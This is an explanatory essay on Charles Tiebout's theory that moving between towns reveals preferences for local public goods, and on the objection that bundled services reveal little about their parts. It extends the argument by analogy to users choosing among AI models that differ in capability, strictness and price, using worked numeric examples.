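# The bundle problem in Tiebout's theory and in the choice of AI models

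## Tiebout's argument that moving reveals preferences

The American economist Charles Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. The theory is usually summarized as people "voting with their feet". A family that wants good schools and will pay for them moves to a town with good schools and high taxes, while a family with no interest in schools goes somewhere cheaper. The bundle problem is an objection to this theory. A town offers its taxes, services and rules as a bundle, and anyone who moves there has to accept all of them, so an observer cannot easily tell which ones attracted that person. The same problem arises with AI models, because users get a model's values together with its capability and price.

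In economics, a jurisdiction is a town, state or other body that taxes and serves the people within its borders. A local public good is a service that the residents of one place share, such as a park or a police force. Economists use the word "sorting" for people with different wants settling in different jurisdictions.

### The free-rider problem

Tiebout was answering the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, who held that no market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods. Samuelson defined a public good as one that everybody consumes in common, so that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. As Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson's example of a private good was bread, which is gone once someone eats it, and his examples of public goods were an outdoor circus and national defense.

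This changes the arithmetic of how much to produce. With bread, everyone faces the same price and buys a different amount, and bakers supply the total. With defense, everyone gets the same amount and values it differently, so it is the valuations that have to add up. If v₁ is what the first resident would pay for one more unit of the service, v₂ what the second would pay, and so on through all n residents, and c is the cost of that unit, then the best level of the service is the one at which

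v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c.

A town of 1,000 households is considering an extra police patrol that would cost $10,000 a year. If the households value the patrol at $12 each on average, it is worth $12,000 to them, so the town should have it.

The town has to know those valuations, though, and residents have no reason to report them honestly. Suppose the town charges each household whatever that household says the patrol is worth. A household that values it at $30 can say $5 and keep $25. The reported total falls from $12,000 to $11,975, and the patrol still goes ahead. But if every household says $5, the total is only $5,000, and the town goes without a patrol that its residents wanted.

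This is the free-rider problem. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the first clear statement of it in English to a long footnote that Musgrave published in 1939. Musgrave reasoned that when many people pay for a service, one of them can contribute less without noticeably affecting the supply, so the others will not retaliate. If everyone does this, the service shrinks. Earlier writers knew that such people existed but regarded them as a "pathological" group. Musgrave did not think that everyone behaved this way either, but he assumed it for the sake of argument. Economists later treated it as what any rational person would do.

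Samuelson concluded that a best level of public spending existed, but in 1955 he wrote of the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach it. Tiebout described how politicians instead guessed what a typical voter wanted and taxed people according to what they could afford.

### Moving in place of buying

Tiebout first offered his alternative in 1951 or 1952, as a student in Musgrave's seminar at the University of Michigan. *The Tiebout Model at Fifty* (Fischel 2006) gives Musgrave's account, in which Tiebout presented the idea so jokingly that it was hard to know whether he meant it. The idea came up again a few years later at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. According to *Sorting Charles Tiebout* (Singleton 2013), a colleague with no children was complaining about the taxes he paid for Evanston's schools. Tiebout told him to just move to Rogers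 Park, then decided that the retort was worth writing up.

Tiebout accepted Musgrave and Samuelson's point about national spending, but a good deal of public spending is not national. In fiscal 1954, American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, while the federal government spent about $15 billion, excluding defense. Tiebout also thought it decisive that a central government takes people's wants as given and tries to adjust its spending to them, whereas local spending is more or less set and people adjust to it by choosing where to live.

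Each town has its own pattern of taxes and services, and a city resident moving to the suburbs chooses the town whose pattern they like best. Parents may want a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else may care about a municipal golf course. Nobody asks them what schools are worth to them, so they have no opportunity to lie about it. To use a town's schools, they must live there and pay its taxes. A household could still pretend to be indifferent to schools by settling in a town with poor ones, but then it would not get good schools. Tiebout wrote that moving or failing to move "replaces the usual market test of willingness to buy a ...". Economists call a want that they infer from what someone chooses, rather than from what they say, a revealed preference.

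The moves also determine how much of each service the country produces. Each town's manager hires police officers, lifeguards and other workers on a national market to serve the population the town has attracted. The managers' combined orders make up the national demand for local services. Managers don't have to find out what residents think, because the residents chose to live there.

### The seven assumptions

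Tiebout listed seven conditions for this to work. In plain words they are:

1. People can move freely, have fixed wants, and move to the town that best satisfies them.
2. People know how towns differ in taxes and services, and they act on the differences.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not restrict where anyone lives. (Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.)
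5. No town's services help or harm people in other towns. Effects of this kind are called spillovers.
6. Every pattern of services has a best size of town, the population at which the services cost least per resident. Something in limited supply, such as land, keeps the town from simply doubling.
7. Towns below their best size try to attract residents, towns above it try to shed them, and towns at their best size try to stay there.

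Tiebout conceded that people lack perfect knowledge and are not perfectly mobile. He noted that hardly anyone had studied how people choose a town, although the few studies he knew of suggested a surprising awareness of local taxes and services. He readily relaxed assumption 5. A town gains when its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and loses when its neighbor polices badly, and he thought a larger body might have to take over a service when such effects are large.

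Tiebout had more difficulty with assumption 7, since no alderman would admit that the city was too big. He answered that people leave an overgrown city on their own, in search of better schools and more parks. A town that wanted to keep its population steady could rely on zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors". The 1956 paper does not discuss whom such agreements kept out. By 1961 Tiebout was blunter about zoning, and Singleton quotes him describing it as a means by which "the rich avoid paying taxes for the poor".

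### The town with the beach

Tiebout illustrated assumption 6 with a town that has a 600-yard beach. Given its residents' tastes, the town's services cost least per person at a population of 13,000, and that many residents want 500 yards of beach. If the population doubled to 26,000, they would want 1,000 yards, 400 more than the town has. A popular town therefore cannot grow indefinitely to take in everyone who likes it, and the rest need a second town of the same kind. Without a limit of this sort, the theory would not determine how many towns there ought to be or explain why everyone with the same tastes should not crowd into one.

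The beach also shows where the theory falls short of a perfect market. If more than 13,000 people want to live in this town, the extra people have to take their next-best option. They lose nothing if there is an identical town down the coast, but they lose something if the nearest substitute has a beach and worse schools. How much they lose depends on how many similar towns there are. Tiebout treated this shortfall as a matter of degree.

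Tiebout used beaches again to show that residents respond to prices. Lifeguards across the country organize and win higher wages, so taxes rise in every town with a beach. Residents who rarely swim must then decide whether the tax they would save elsewhere is worth the cost of moving. If enough of them leave, the country employs fewer lifeguards, much as it would if people bought lifeguarding directly. The higher the cost of moving, the more people stay in towns that no longer suit them, and the less their choice of town reveals about their preferences. Tiebout did not want critics to make too much of this, because shoppers also pay to get to the shops.

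### The severe version

To find out what a perfect result would require, Tiebout built a second model, which he called more "severe". It begins with only private goods. The law in each town requires residents to spend their money in a particular pattern, with set amounts for goods such as bread and shoes. People would move to the town whose pattern matched what they would have bought anyway. The town managers would then replace the middlemen and buy those goods for the residents, and the economy would produce exactly what it did before.

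Tiebout then replaces the private goods with public ones and assumes infinitely many towns, each offering a different pattern of services. He also assumes that an extra unit of service always costs the same, that twice as many people need twice as much service, and that a town may have a single inhabitant. Everyone then finds a town that exactly matches their preferences, and the total demand for public services is what a market would have set.

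Tiebout called this model "not even a first approximation of reality". It does not limit the number of towns, so there could be as many towns as people, which would solve the public goods problem by "making each person his own municipal government". He called that solution trite. He included the model to show how much one has to assume before towns match a private market. One assumption, that twice the people need twice the service, is odder than he acknowledged. It implies that one person's use takes something away from another's, so the good is no longer public in Samuelson's sense. The economist Truman Bewley later developed a formal critique around conditions of this kind.

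One-person towns would also eliminate the bundle problem, since each resident would choose everything in the town's package. But a good is public because people share it, and people who share a town also have to share its package.

### What Tiebout knew about bundles

Tiebout recognized that each town offers a "bundle of services", a phrase he used in assumption 6, and he noted in a footnote that people also want to live among "nice" people (the quotation marks are his). His remedy, here as elsewhere, was to have more towns, because each person could then come closer to satisfying all of their wants at once. More towns may well make movers more content, but they are much less help to an observer trying to learn people's preferences from their moves. A family that picks a suburb with good schools, a golf course and agreeable neighbors has shown that it prefers that combination to the others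 on offer, and perhaps nothing more exact than that.

Samuelson raised different doubts in a 1958 reply, which Singleton describes. He pointed out that people disagree about school spending even within a supposedly uniform suburb, and he questioned the ethics of letting groups "run out" on their social responsibilities. He also compared choosing a town to marriage, where the person chosen has preferences too. Tiebout objected that towns are like firms and want only customers. He had already partly conceded the main question, however. In a letter, he told Samuelson he was inclined to agree that mobility provides "no formal solution", and said that he had elsewhere used phrases such as "less of a problem" and "some choice".

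The paper had fewer than 50 citations when Tiebout died in 1968. Interest grew sharply only after the economist Wallace Oates tested the idea against house prices the following year, and by 2013 the paper had nearly 11,500 citations. Later economists have mostly treated the theory as a benchmark. Thomas Nechyba, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007), likens it to the first welfare theorem, which states the conditions under which competitive markets are efficient. No real market fully meets those conditions, but economists still use the theorem. On this reading, it is more useful to ask how much pressure the threat of losing residents puts on a town when some of the seven assumptions fail than to argue over whether Tiebout's theory "holds".

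The theory extends to AI by analogy. A provider (a company that offers an AI model) sets terms much as a town does, and users accept them or go elsewhere. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which providers first commit to how their AI models will converse, and users then choose among them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) draws a parallel with social media, where people already "vote with their feet" by leaving large networks for smaller ones whose norms suit them better. Some sorting has begun among AI users too. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's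 company, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude.

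## Why choosing a bundle reveals little about its parts

A Republican who chooses Grok may like its answers to political questions, its price, or its skill at writing code, and an observer who sees only the subscription cannot tell these motives apart. The bundle objection applies to all the attributes of a bundle, such as a town's school quality and tax rate, or an AI model's skill at mathematics and readiness to refuse requests.

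Bundling causes a loss of welfare, because people end up with bundles that suit them poorly, and a loss of information, because observers learn little about what people want from any single attribute. Either loss can happen without the other. A user who dislikes an AI model's refusals and writes to the provider about them has given the provider the missing information but still has the same AI model. A user who never runs into a refusal has lost nothing, yet the provider may count that person as a supporter of its refusal policy. Tiebout's theory has to avoid both losses, because he argued that moving would both give people what they wanted and reveal what they wanted.

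### Three users and two AI models

Suppose, to take an invented example, that AI models differ only in capability, strictness (how readily they refuse requests) and price. Capability and strictness each run from 0 to 10. Every user attaches a weight to each of them, which is what one more point is worth to that user in dollars a month. The user's utility, or overall benefit, is then

utility = (capability weight × capability) + (strictness weight × strictness) − price.

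Someone who wants more refusals has a positive strictness weight, and someone who wants fewer has a negative one.

AI model A has capability 8 and strictness 3, and model B has capability 5 and strictness 9. Both cost $20 a month. A parent, an accountant and a novelist all put a weight of 5 on capability, but the parent puts +2 on strictness, the accountant 0 and the novelist −2. The parent values A at (5 × 8) + (2 × 3) − 20 = 26 and B at (5 × 5) + (2 × 9) − 20 = 23.

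| User | Strictness weight | Utility from A | Utility from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | +2 | 26 | 23 |
| Accountant | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Novelist | −2 | 14 | −13 |

All three choose A. The amounts that the parent and the novelist would pay to change it measure how poorly it suits them. The parent would pay $12 a month more for an AI model with A's capability and B's strictness, because B is six points stricter and each point is worth $2 to the parent, but nobody sells such a model. The novelist would pay $6 a month to remove all of A's refusals.

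The three users' strictness weights average zero. If they voted on strictness alone, one would ask for more, one would ask for less and one would abstain. But the provider of A sees that all three subscribe and may conclude that the public likes a lenient AI model. Suppose the provider acts on this mistake and cuts A's strictness from 3 to 2. The parent's utility falls to 24, which is still higher than B would give, so the parent stays. The provider loses no subscribers and takes this as confirmation that the public likes leniency.

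### How much one choice rules out

Write c for a user's weight on capability and s for the weight on strictness. Anyone who picks A over B has shown that

8c + 3s − 20 ≥ 5c + 9s − 20,

which simplifies to c ≥ 2s. The strictness weight is at most half the capability weight. Even an observer who somehow knew that c was 5 would learn only that s was 2.5 or less, and that covers the parent, the accountant, the novelist and a user who detests every refusal.

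An observer can learn more from a larger menu. Suppose the menu also includes AI model C, with capability 7, strictness 6 and the same $20 price. The parent switches to C, which gives them a utility of 27. The accountant and the novelist would get only 15 and 3 from C, so they stay with A. The parent's rejection of A shows that 3s ≥ c, and their rejection of B shows that 2c ≥ 3s. If c is 5, the parent's strictness weight must lie between about 1.7 and 3.3. The observer now knows that the parent wants more refusals, but still cannot tell the accountant from the novelist.

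A person who chooses one of J bundles (including buying nothing, if that is an option) rejects J − 1 others, and each rejection yields one inequality. The inequalities narrow the range of possible weights but don't give a value for any of them. Each additional attribute adds an unknown weight to all of the inequalities, and towns differ in many attributes.

An observer can learn somewhat more from prices. Suppose the menu again has only A and B, and the provider of A raises its price until the parent leaves. The parent leaves once A costs over $3 more than B, so the observer learns that 3c − 6s = 3. This shows exactly how much the parent prefers A, but not the weights, which could be 5 and 2, 3 and 1, or 7 and 3. Economists have statistical methods that recover individual weights from many such choices, but the methods need bundles that differ from one another in the right ways.

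No method can infer from people's choices how much they value each of two attributes that always rise and fall together. Suppose every AI model on the market has the same score for strictness as for capability, such as 5 and 5, 7 and 7, or 9 and 9. If a user gives capability a weight of c and strictness a weight of s, utility is (c + s) × score − price, so only the sum of the weights affects what the user buys. Users with weights of 5 and 2, 7 and 0, and 9 and −2 will therefore make identical choices at any set of prices, even though the first wants refusals and the third dislikes them. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of such data could separate one attribute's effect from the other's. The same problem arises with towns if every town with good schools also has little crime.

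A product that breaks the pattern does help. Suppose a provider introduces an AI model with capability 9 and strictness 2, at the same price as the existing model that scores 9 on both. The user with weights of 5 and 2 prefers the stricter model, the user with 9 and −2 prefers the new one, and the user with 7 and 0 has no preference.

### The menu that a perfect match requires

Tiebout's remedy for a poor match was to have more towns, but the towns also have to differ. *Foot Voting, Decentralization, and Development* (Somin, 2018) cites Tiebout's remark that people come closer to what they want as communities grow in number and variety. The variety required grows very fast with the number of questions people care about. Suppose users care about five questions of AI behavior, such as whether an AI model takes sides on political issues, and each question has three possible answers. A menu with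 every combination would have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 AI models. Offering each at three levels of capability would require 729, and ten questions instead of five would require 59,049 even at a single level.

If all 243 AI models were sold at one price, every user could have their favorite answer to every question. An observer would also learn much more from each choice. Of the 242 models a user turned down, ten would differ from the chosen one in a single answer, so the observer would have a separate comparison for each question. The choice would still not show how strongly the user felt, because someone who slightly prefers an answer buys the same model as someone who would pay much more for it.

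In the severe version of Tiebout's theory, which has infinitely many towns, residents' choices would reveal how they value the individual parts of a bundle. A town with three police patrols would have a neighbor that was identical except for a fourth patrol and slightly higher taxes. A resident who stayed in the first town would show that the fourth patrol was not worth the extra taxes to them. Every possible bundle would be on offer, so residents could also find one that matched their preferences.

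Real towns cannot multiply like this because residents share the cost of a town's services. In Tiebout's beach town, services cost least per person at a population of 13,000. Filling 243 towns of that size would take about 3.2 million people who could live in any of the towns and whose tastes were spread evenly across the 243 combinations. Someone with an unusual combination of tastes would find few neighbors to share the cost with.

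New towns can fill some of the gaps. Nechyba argues in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* that when existing governments serve some households badly, new jurisdictions may form to attract them, as new firms do in private markets. This works best where many people want the same missing bundle. In a 2022 comment on the economics website Econlib, a reader named Ian Fillmore said economists should study why so few of the conceivable bundles ever appear. For elections, he pointed to the median voter theorem, under which competing candidates move toward the voter in the middle and so end up resembling each other. He found competition between jurisdictions more interesting. Another reader added that a place also comes with its climate and its people, so even someone who could move for free would probably not find exactly what they wanted.

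### Kling and the county he did not leave

The economist Arnold Kling has made this objection several times, first about where he lived. In 2009 the writer Will Wilkinson remarked that Kling complained a lot about Montgomery County, Maryland, but had not moved. Kling took this as a claim that he had a revealed preference for his local government, and he denied it on Econlib (2009). He wrote that politicians in nearby places were much the same, and that moving far away would take him from his friends, colleagues and children. Wilkinson answered in the comments that Kling evidently valued being near his family more than freedom from government, which was fine, but that he should be clear about it.

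Wilkinson's reading is correct, and it illustrates the bundle problem. Kling's decision to stay shows that family and friends outweighed whatever he disliked about the county, but he could have been mildly irritated by its government or loathed it. Another reader made the better argument that Arlington and Fairfax counties, just across the river in Virginia, had much less intrusive governments. Moving 15 minutes away would have given Kling a different government and kept him about as close to his friends. If that reader was right about Virginia, Kling's decision to stay is some evidence of how much the county's government bothered him, because the two bundles differ in fewer ways.

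A year later, on Econlib (2010), Kling moved from discussing staying put to discussing the bundle itself. He was content to have experts run his area's water system, but the same government also gave him land-use regulations, expensive construction projects and what he considered featherbedding by the teachers' union. He resented this bundling as many people resent cable television packages, and he wanted to separate out the services that private firms could easily provide.

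The objection came up again in 2012, in response to a different criticism of Tiebout's theory. On Econlib (2012), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the theory implies local governments without waste or redistribution, which he thought absurd. His main explanation was that towns have little incentive to compete hard, however many of them there are. A business owner who finds a cheaper way to produce something keeps the savings, but a mayor who does so keeps nothing. Kling commented that weak incentives to improve could not fully explain why bad governments still have constituents. He thought the answer had to involve barriers to choice. Let Thousand Nations Bloom's *More Complications to the Tiebout Model* (2012) names two that he had raised: leaving is costly, and bundling local services makes it easier to add wasteful spending.

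The invented AI market shows how bundling could have that effect. If B stayed the same, A could become $3 a month worse in any respect before the parent left, $15 worse before the accountant left, and $27 worse before the novelist left. A town with a beautiful beach or a strong job market can similarly waste some money before residents leave.

Caplan and Kling also criticized different things. Justin Ross, another commenter on Caplan's post, objected that Tiebout had only tried to show that mobility could plausibly reveal preferences for public goods, and had not claimed that mayors would be efficient. Bundling is a problem for Tiebout's original claim, but if Ross is right, Caplan's complaint about waste applies mainly to what later economists built on the theory.

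Kling returned to the subject in his newsletter in 2022, when he approvingly quoted the economist Nathan Goodman on bundling in elections and extended the point to competition between jurisdictions. Goodman discussed Kling's response that May in Econlib's *On the limits of Tiebout competition*, where he distinguished Kling's concern, the options open to citizens, from Caplan's, the motives of officials. One reader, Jon Murphy, offered his own recent choice of where to take a job as an example in Tiebout's favor, because he had made it partly on the basis that he preferred North Carolina's taxes and services to New York's. Another reader asked whether he would not rather have picked the best of each state, and Murphy replied, "Absolutely." Someone who knew only that Murphy had taken a job in North Carolina could not have told how much the taxes influenced his choice.

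### Ballots are bundles too

Defenders of Tiebout can reply that voting, the usual alternative to moving, has the same defect. Goodman's original post, which Cafe Hayek's *Some Non-Covid Links* (2022) quotes at length, describes this problem. A voter who likes a candidate's foreign policy but dislikes their views on financial regulation cannot indicate this on a ballot. A voter may even condemn something the incumbent did but still vote for them because the opponent is worse on another issue.

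A package can pass unanimously even when each of its parts would fail on its own. Suppose three residents vote on a park, a library and a bus route. Each resident would gain $100 from a different project and pay $10 in tax for each of the other two. If the town votes on each project separately, every project fails by two to one. If it holds a single vote on all three, the package passes unanimously because each resident comes out $80 ahead. That result doesn't show unanimous support for the park, which two of the three residents would reject on its own. In *It Is Easy for Multi-Issue Bundles to Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, Jones, Chervenak and Christakis confirm that bundling usually benefits the group, but they also find that it can easily produce the opposite result to voting issue by issue, however many votes the bundle receives.

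Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that moving is nonetheless better than voting. He calls this foot voting, meaning that people express a political preference by moving or leaving instead of casting a ballot. In *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (2014), he puts the probability that one vote decides an American presidential election at roughly 1 in 60 million. Somin (2010), in *Foot Voting, Political Ignorance, and Constitutional Design*, cites estimates for 2008 that give a Californian's vote a 1 in 100 million chance of being decisive and a vote in a few small states ten times that chance. Somin argues that we would not say people had freedom of religion if they had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding which religion to practice. Someone who decides where to live usually gets to live there, and even a person who has to persuade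 a large family to move has perhaps one vote in ten.

Somin's second argument, which follows from the first, is that voters have little reason to become informed. If a better president would be worth $10,000 to a voter, a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth about a sixtieth of a cent, which hardly justifies an evening of reading about policy. Surveys suggest that many people don't do that reading. In one from 2009 that Somin cites, only 24 percent of Americans knew that the "cap and trade" bill then before Congress concerned the environment. If a better town is worth the same $10,000 to someone choosing where to live, they get the whole amount by choosing well, so they have reason to find out which town is better. Somin made a similar comparison in an essay excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), suggesting that most people put more research into their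 last television than into their last vote.

His main historical evidence is the migration of Black Americans out of the South in the early twentieth century. Most of the migrants had very little schooling, and southern state governments often tried to keep them ignorant of conditions elsewhere. Millions still learned that life was better in the North and moved there.

In *Looking But Not Seeing*, the political theorist Gunn disputes the argument about information. Somin treats ignorance as a choice people make because learning more isn't worth the effort. Gunn thinks people are mostly unaware of what they are missing, so a stronger incentive would not make them look for it. He also doubts that the migration from the South is a good guide to other decisions, because the evil of racial persecution was much easier to recognize than which jurisdiction has the better approach to unemployment.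 Gunn's criticism matters most for the attributes that are hardest to see. Every user knows what an AI model costs, but a user who has never considered that some models admit ignorance more readily than others will not compare them on that, however important the choice.

Somin accepts that moving is costly and that people from persecuted minorities may have few safe places to go, though he thinks critics exaggerate these limits. He does not claim that moving can replace voting. His case is fairly strong as a comparison between two ways of choosing, and it answers much of the complaint about poor matches. A mover gets the available bundle they like best, while a voter gets whichever bundle the majority preferred. Similarly, the parent can buy AI model C when it is available, but if the three users had to vote on one AI model to share, the accountant and the novelist would outvote the parent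 and choose A.

Comparing moves with votes is much less helpful to an observer who wants to know what people think of a particular policy. Ballots are hard to interpret, but so are moves, and elections sometimes include a referendum on a single question. A move can answer a single question only if two towns happen to differ in just one respect. People also move for reasons unrelated to government. Somin himself lists job opportunities and a good economic climate among the main causes of migration between regions, and Tiebout had to assume that jobs did not limit where people could live.

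Somin points out that movers sometimes need less knowledge than voters, because they can act on the fact that life is better in one region than in another without knowing whether government policy is the cause. He sees this as an advantage of foot voting, but it makes the observer's task harder. People who moved without knowing what made the region better were not expressing a view of its policies, so an observer cannot infer one from the move.

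## Bewley and the conditions under which Tiebout's theory holds

The most cited attack on Tiebout's theory concerns whether moving gives people what they want, which matters even to someone with no interest in inferring their preferences from their moves. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Truman Bewley (1981) proved a rigorous version of the theory, but most of the paper consists of examples in which more general versions fail. He concluded that Tiebout's idea "does not lead to a satisfactory general theory of local public goods".

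Bewley asked whether an equilibrium exists in Tiebout's theory and whether it is efficient. An equilibrium is an arrangement of residents, taxes and services that nobody has a reason to change, either by moving or by altering what a town offers. It is efficient, or "Pareto optimal", if no other arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Bewley's objection is separate from the bundle problem, which concerns what an observer can infer about one attribute from one person's move. Both objections apply when there are too few towns for the variety of people's tastes, and when a town cannot offer different terms to people with different tastes.

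### Public goods that behave like bread

Bewley's rigorous version closely follows the more rigorous part of Tiebout's paper, and its equilibria exist and are efficient. He achieved this only with "very special assumptions" that make local public goods "essentially private". In *Anonymous Pricing in Public Goods Economies*, Conley and Wooders (2000) say Bewley concluded that Tiebout's mechanism works only for public services, by which they mean private goods that a government supplies.

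The difference comes down to cost. Suppose garbage collection costs $20 a month for each household, however many households a town has. A town of 1,000 pays $20,000 and a town of 2,000 pays $40,000, so nobody saves anything by sharing a town. If one more unit of the service costs k dollars per household, Samuelson's condition for the best level of service becomes

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = n × k.

If all the residents have the same tastes, this reduces to v = k. Each household compares how much it values the service with how much the service costs, as it would when buying bread.

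A fireworks show is different because it costs the town $20,000 whether 1,000 or 2,000 households watch. Each household pays $20 in a town of 1,000 households and $10 in a town of 2,000. Each new household lowers everyone else's bill, but a family deciding where to live has no reason to count that benefit to others. Families can therefore make sensible choices for themselves and still end up poorly distributed among towns.

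In the Princeton lecture slides *Local Public Finance*, Zidar (2018) adds to Tiebout's conditions the requirement that every resident of a town pay the same fixed tax. The theory may fail if towns raise money through property taxes, if services become cheaper per person as a town grows, or if there are too few towns. Zidar refers students to Bewley for more on these failures.

### When someone is always left over

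Conley and Wooders use three identical people to show how an equilibrium can fail to exist. Put in dollars, any two people who form a town gain $600 a month between them. One person alone gains nothing, and neither do three people in one town, because they get in each other's way. Suppose Ana and Ben form a town and take $300 each. Carla, who has nothing, can offer Ana $350 to leave Ben and form a town with her, and keep the other $250. Ben can then offer Carla $300 to leave Ana, and so on without end.

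No way of dividing the money stops this. If a, b and c are the three people's gains, no pair has a reason to break away only if

a + b ≥ 600, a + c ≥ 600 and b + c ≥ 600.

Adding these together shows that the three people would need at least $900 in total, but there is only $600 to share. The example comes from Conley and Wooders, who name the problem as one of the difficulties that led Bewley to his conclusion. Economists had known of the problem since at least 1967.

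Myrna Wooders also gave the main reply. Suppose that anyone who leaves to form a new town has to pay $100 in moving and setup costs. Ana and Ben form a town and give Carla part of their gains, so that everyone has $200. A pair that broke away would gain $600 and pay $200 in costs, leaving them with the $400 they already have, so nobody has a reason to move.

With three people, the moving cost must be at least $100 to keep everyone in place, but this minimum shrinks as the population grows. If 1,001 people want to live in pairs, 500 pairs gain $300,000 in total and one person is left over. Dividing the total equally gives everyone about $299.70, so a moving cost of 30 cents is enough.

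Wooders proved a general result of this kind in 1980. It assumes that small groups can achieve almost all of the gains from sharing, a condition called small group effectiveness. Under this condition, as the population grows, the proportion of people who cannot join a town of the best size for them falls toward zero, and an approximate equilibrium exists. Allouch, Conley and Wooders (2008), in *Anonymous Price Taking Equilibrium in Tiebout Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, say that Bewley did not recognize how important this condition is. The condition is close to Tiebout's assumption that every pattern of services has a best town size, which Conley and Wooders regard as more or less the definition of a local public good.

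This answers the worry about existence well, at least for large populations with fairly common tastes. It requires many people of each type, so it offers less to someone with an unusual combination of wants. Somebody also has to compensate the people left over. Conley and Wooders suggest that a central government could tax some towns slightly and pay the less fortunate ones.

An equilibrium can also exist and be a bad one. Tresch (2008) describes a case in *Public Sector Economics Chapter Summaries* where everyone ends up in a single overcrowded place. Suppose 12,000 people live in one town and each gets a benefit worth $60 a month from its services. If they split evenly between two towns, each would get $90. But nobody moves to the empty site, because the first person there would get only $10, since one taxpayer can't pay for much of a park.

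Someone who could found a whole town at once would break the deadlock. Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, says competition between towns could mean, among other things, that any entrepreneur can propose a new community with its own rules. Conley and Wooders assume something similar, since in their equilibrium no firm could profit by setting up a town of any kind. These arguments depend heavily on the assumption that new towns can be founded freely, which is harder to do than starting an ordinary business.

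### The same terms for everyone

Anonymous terms are prices or policies that are the same for everyone, whatever their tastes. A town's tax code is anonymous, and so is an AI subscription that costs $20 whether or not the subscriber likes the AI model's refusals. Conley and Wooders (1997), in *Equivalence of the Core and Competitive Equilibrium in a Tiebout Economy*, take anonymity to be Bewley's main point. If a town charged residents according to how much they valued its services, the free-rider problem would return, so Tiebout's theory can answer Samuelson only if it works with anonymous terms. Bewley found cases in which anonymous prices lead only to inefficient outcomes, and others in which no anonymous prices could support an efficient one.

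Stiglitz illustrates why with two groups who differ only in how much they like public goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a park costs $3,000 a month however many people use it. A hundred keen households value it at $40 a month each, and a hundred lukewarm households value it at $10. Together they value it at $5,000 a month, so the park is worth having.

An equal tax would be $15 per household. The lukewarm households would lose $5 each, so they would leave for a town with no park and no tax. The keen households would then pay $30 each and be $10 better off. The sorting looks successful even though the lukewarm households have lost a park that they would have enjoyed and that would have cost nothing extra to share with them.

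If the town knew which households were keen, it could charge them $22 and the others $8, and everyone would be better off than under separation. But it does not know, and a keen household would claim to be lukewarm in order to pay $8. Stiglitz points out that a town may be able to get around this if it can monitor use. Suppose it sells a full pass for $22 and a weekend pass for $8, and weekend access is worth $20 to a keen household and $9 to a lukewarm one. A keen household buys the full pass because it gains $18 from it, compared with $12 from the weekend pass. A lukewarm household buys the weekend pass.

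| Arrangement | Gain per keen household | Gain per lukewarm household | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town, equal tax, nobody can leave | $25 | −$5 | $2,000 |
| Two towns, one with a park | $10 | $0 | $1,000 |
| One town, tax set by taste | $18 | $2 | $2,000 |
| One town, choice of passes | $18 | $1 | $1,900 |

The passes leave some of the park's capacity unused, since it has room for the lukewarm households on weekdays too. But the terms are anonymous, because anyone may buy either pass, and the passes recover most of what is lost through separation. An observer can also see which households are keen on the park from the passes they buy, instead of guessing from where they live. A town cannot do this with clean air or a quiet street, because it cannot sell residents less of either.

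Anonymity is harder to achieve when people care who their neighbors are. Conley and Wooders observe that guests at a dance care how many men and women come, and parents similarly care about the other children at a school. In earlier versions of the theory, a person's type determined both their tastes and their effect on others. A town that charged newcomers for their effect on others was therefore also charging them according to their tastes, which it could not observe.

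Conley and Wooders separate people's tastes from the traits that affect others. The organizer of the dance can charge men and women different prices without knowing whether anyone prefers jazz to country music. A town that is short of plumbers can charge plumbers less without asking what sort of car they like. Their 1997 paper proves that, when small groups are effective, prices based only on these observable traits produce exactly the outcomes that no group could improve on by leaving to form its own town. The result fails if the relevant traits are hidden. Conley and Wooders reply that ordinary markets fail in the same way when people conceal something that affects others, as when sick people buy insurance as though they were healthy.

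The proof meets Bewley's demand for anonymity, though real towns rarely set taxes by occupation, let alone by how well a family's children behave in class. The proof also requires a price for every conceivable town, including those that nobody has built. Conley and Wooders defend this by noting that theories of ordinary markets also have to price goods that nobody makes, such as a purple polka-dotted Mercedes. That seems a fair defense of the theorem, but a family that could get a quote for any combination of schools, patrols and taxes would not have a bundle problem.

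### Too few towns for the variety of tastes

A lecture from Bocconi University's undergraduate course in public finance describes a simple case where sorting works. There are two towns and two kinds of household, families with children and elderly people who place no value on schools. If a family lives in the town where the elderly are the majority, an elderly household must be living in the families' town, and the two will gladly swap. Swaps continue until the groups have separated. The elderly town then spends nothing on schools, the families' town spends as much as families want, and both amounts are efficient.

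This works because there are as many towns as kinds of household. *Local Residential Sorting and Public Goods Provision*, a paper on a classroom demonstration of the theory, lists as a condition for the best result that there must be at least as many communities as types of consumer.

Suppose that couples join the elderly, who want to spend nothing on schools, and the families, who want to spend $10,000 per household. The couples want to spend $4,000. If they dislike every dollar of excess or shortfall equally, they will settle with the elderly, because $0 is closer to $4,000 than $10,000 is. This poor match reduces their welfare, which is the kind of loss Bewley and his successors study. An observer who sees the couples settle in a town without schools may also conclude that they don't want schools, which is the bundle problem. A third town that spent $4,000 per household would solve both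 problems.

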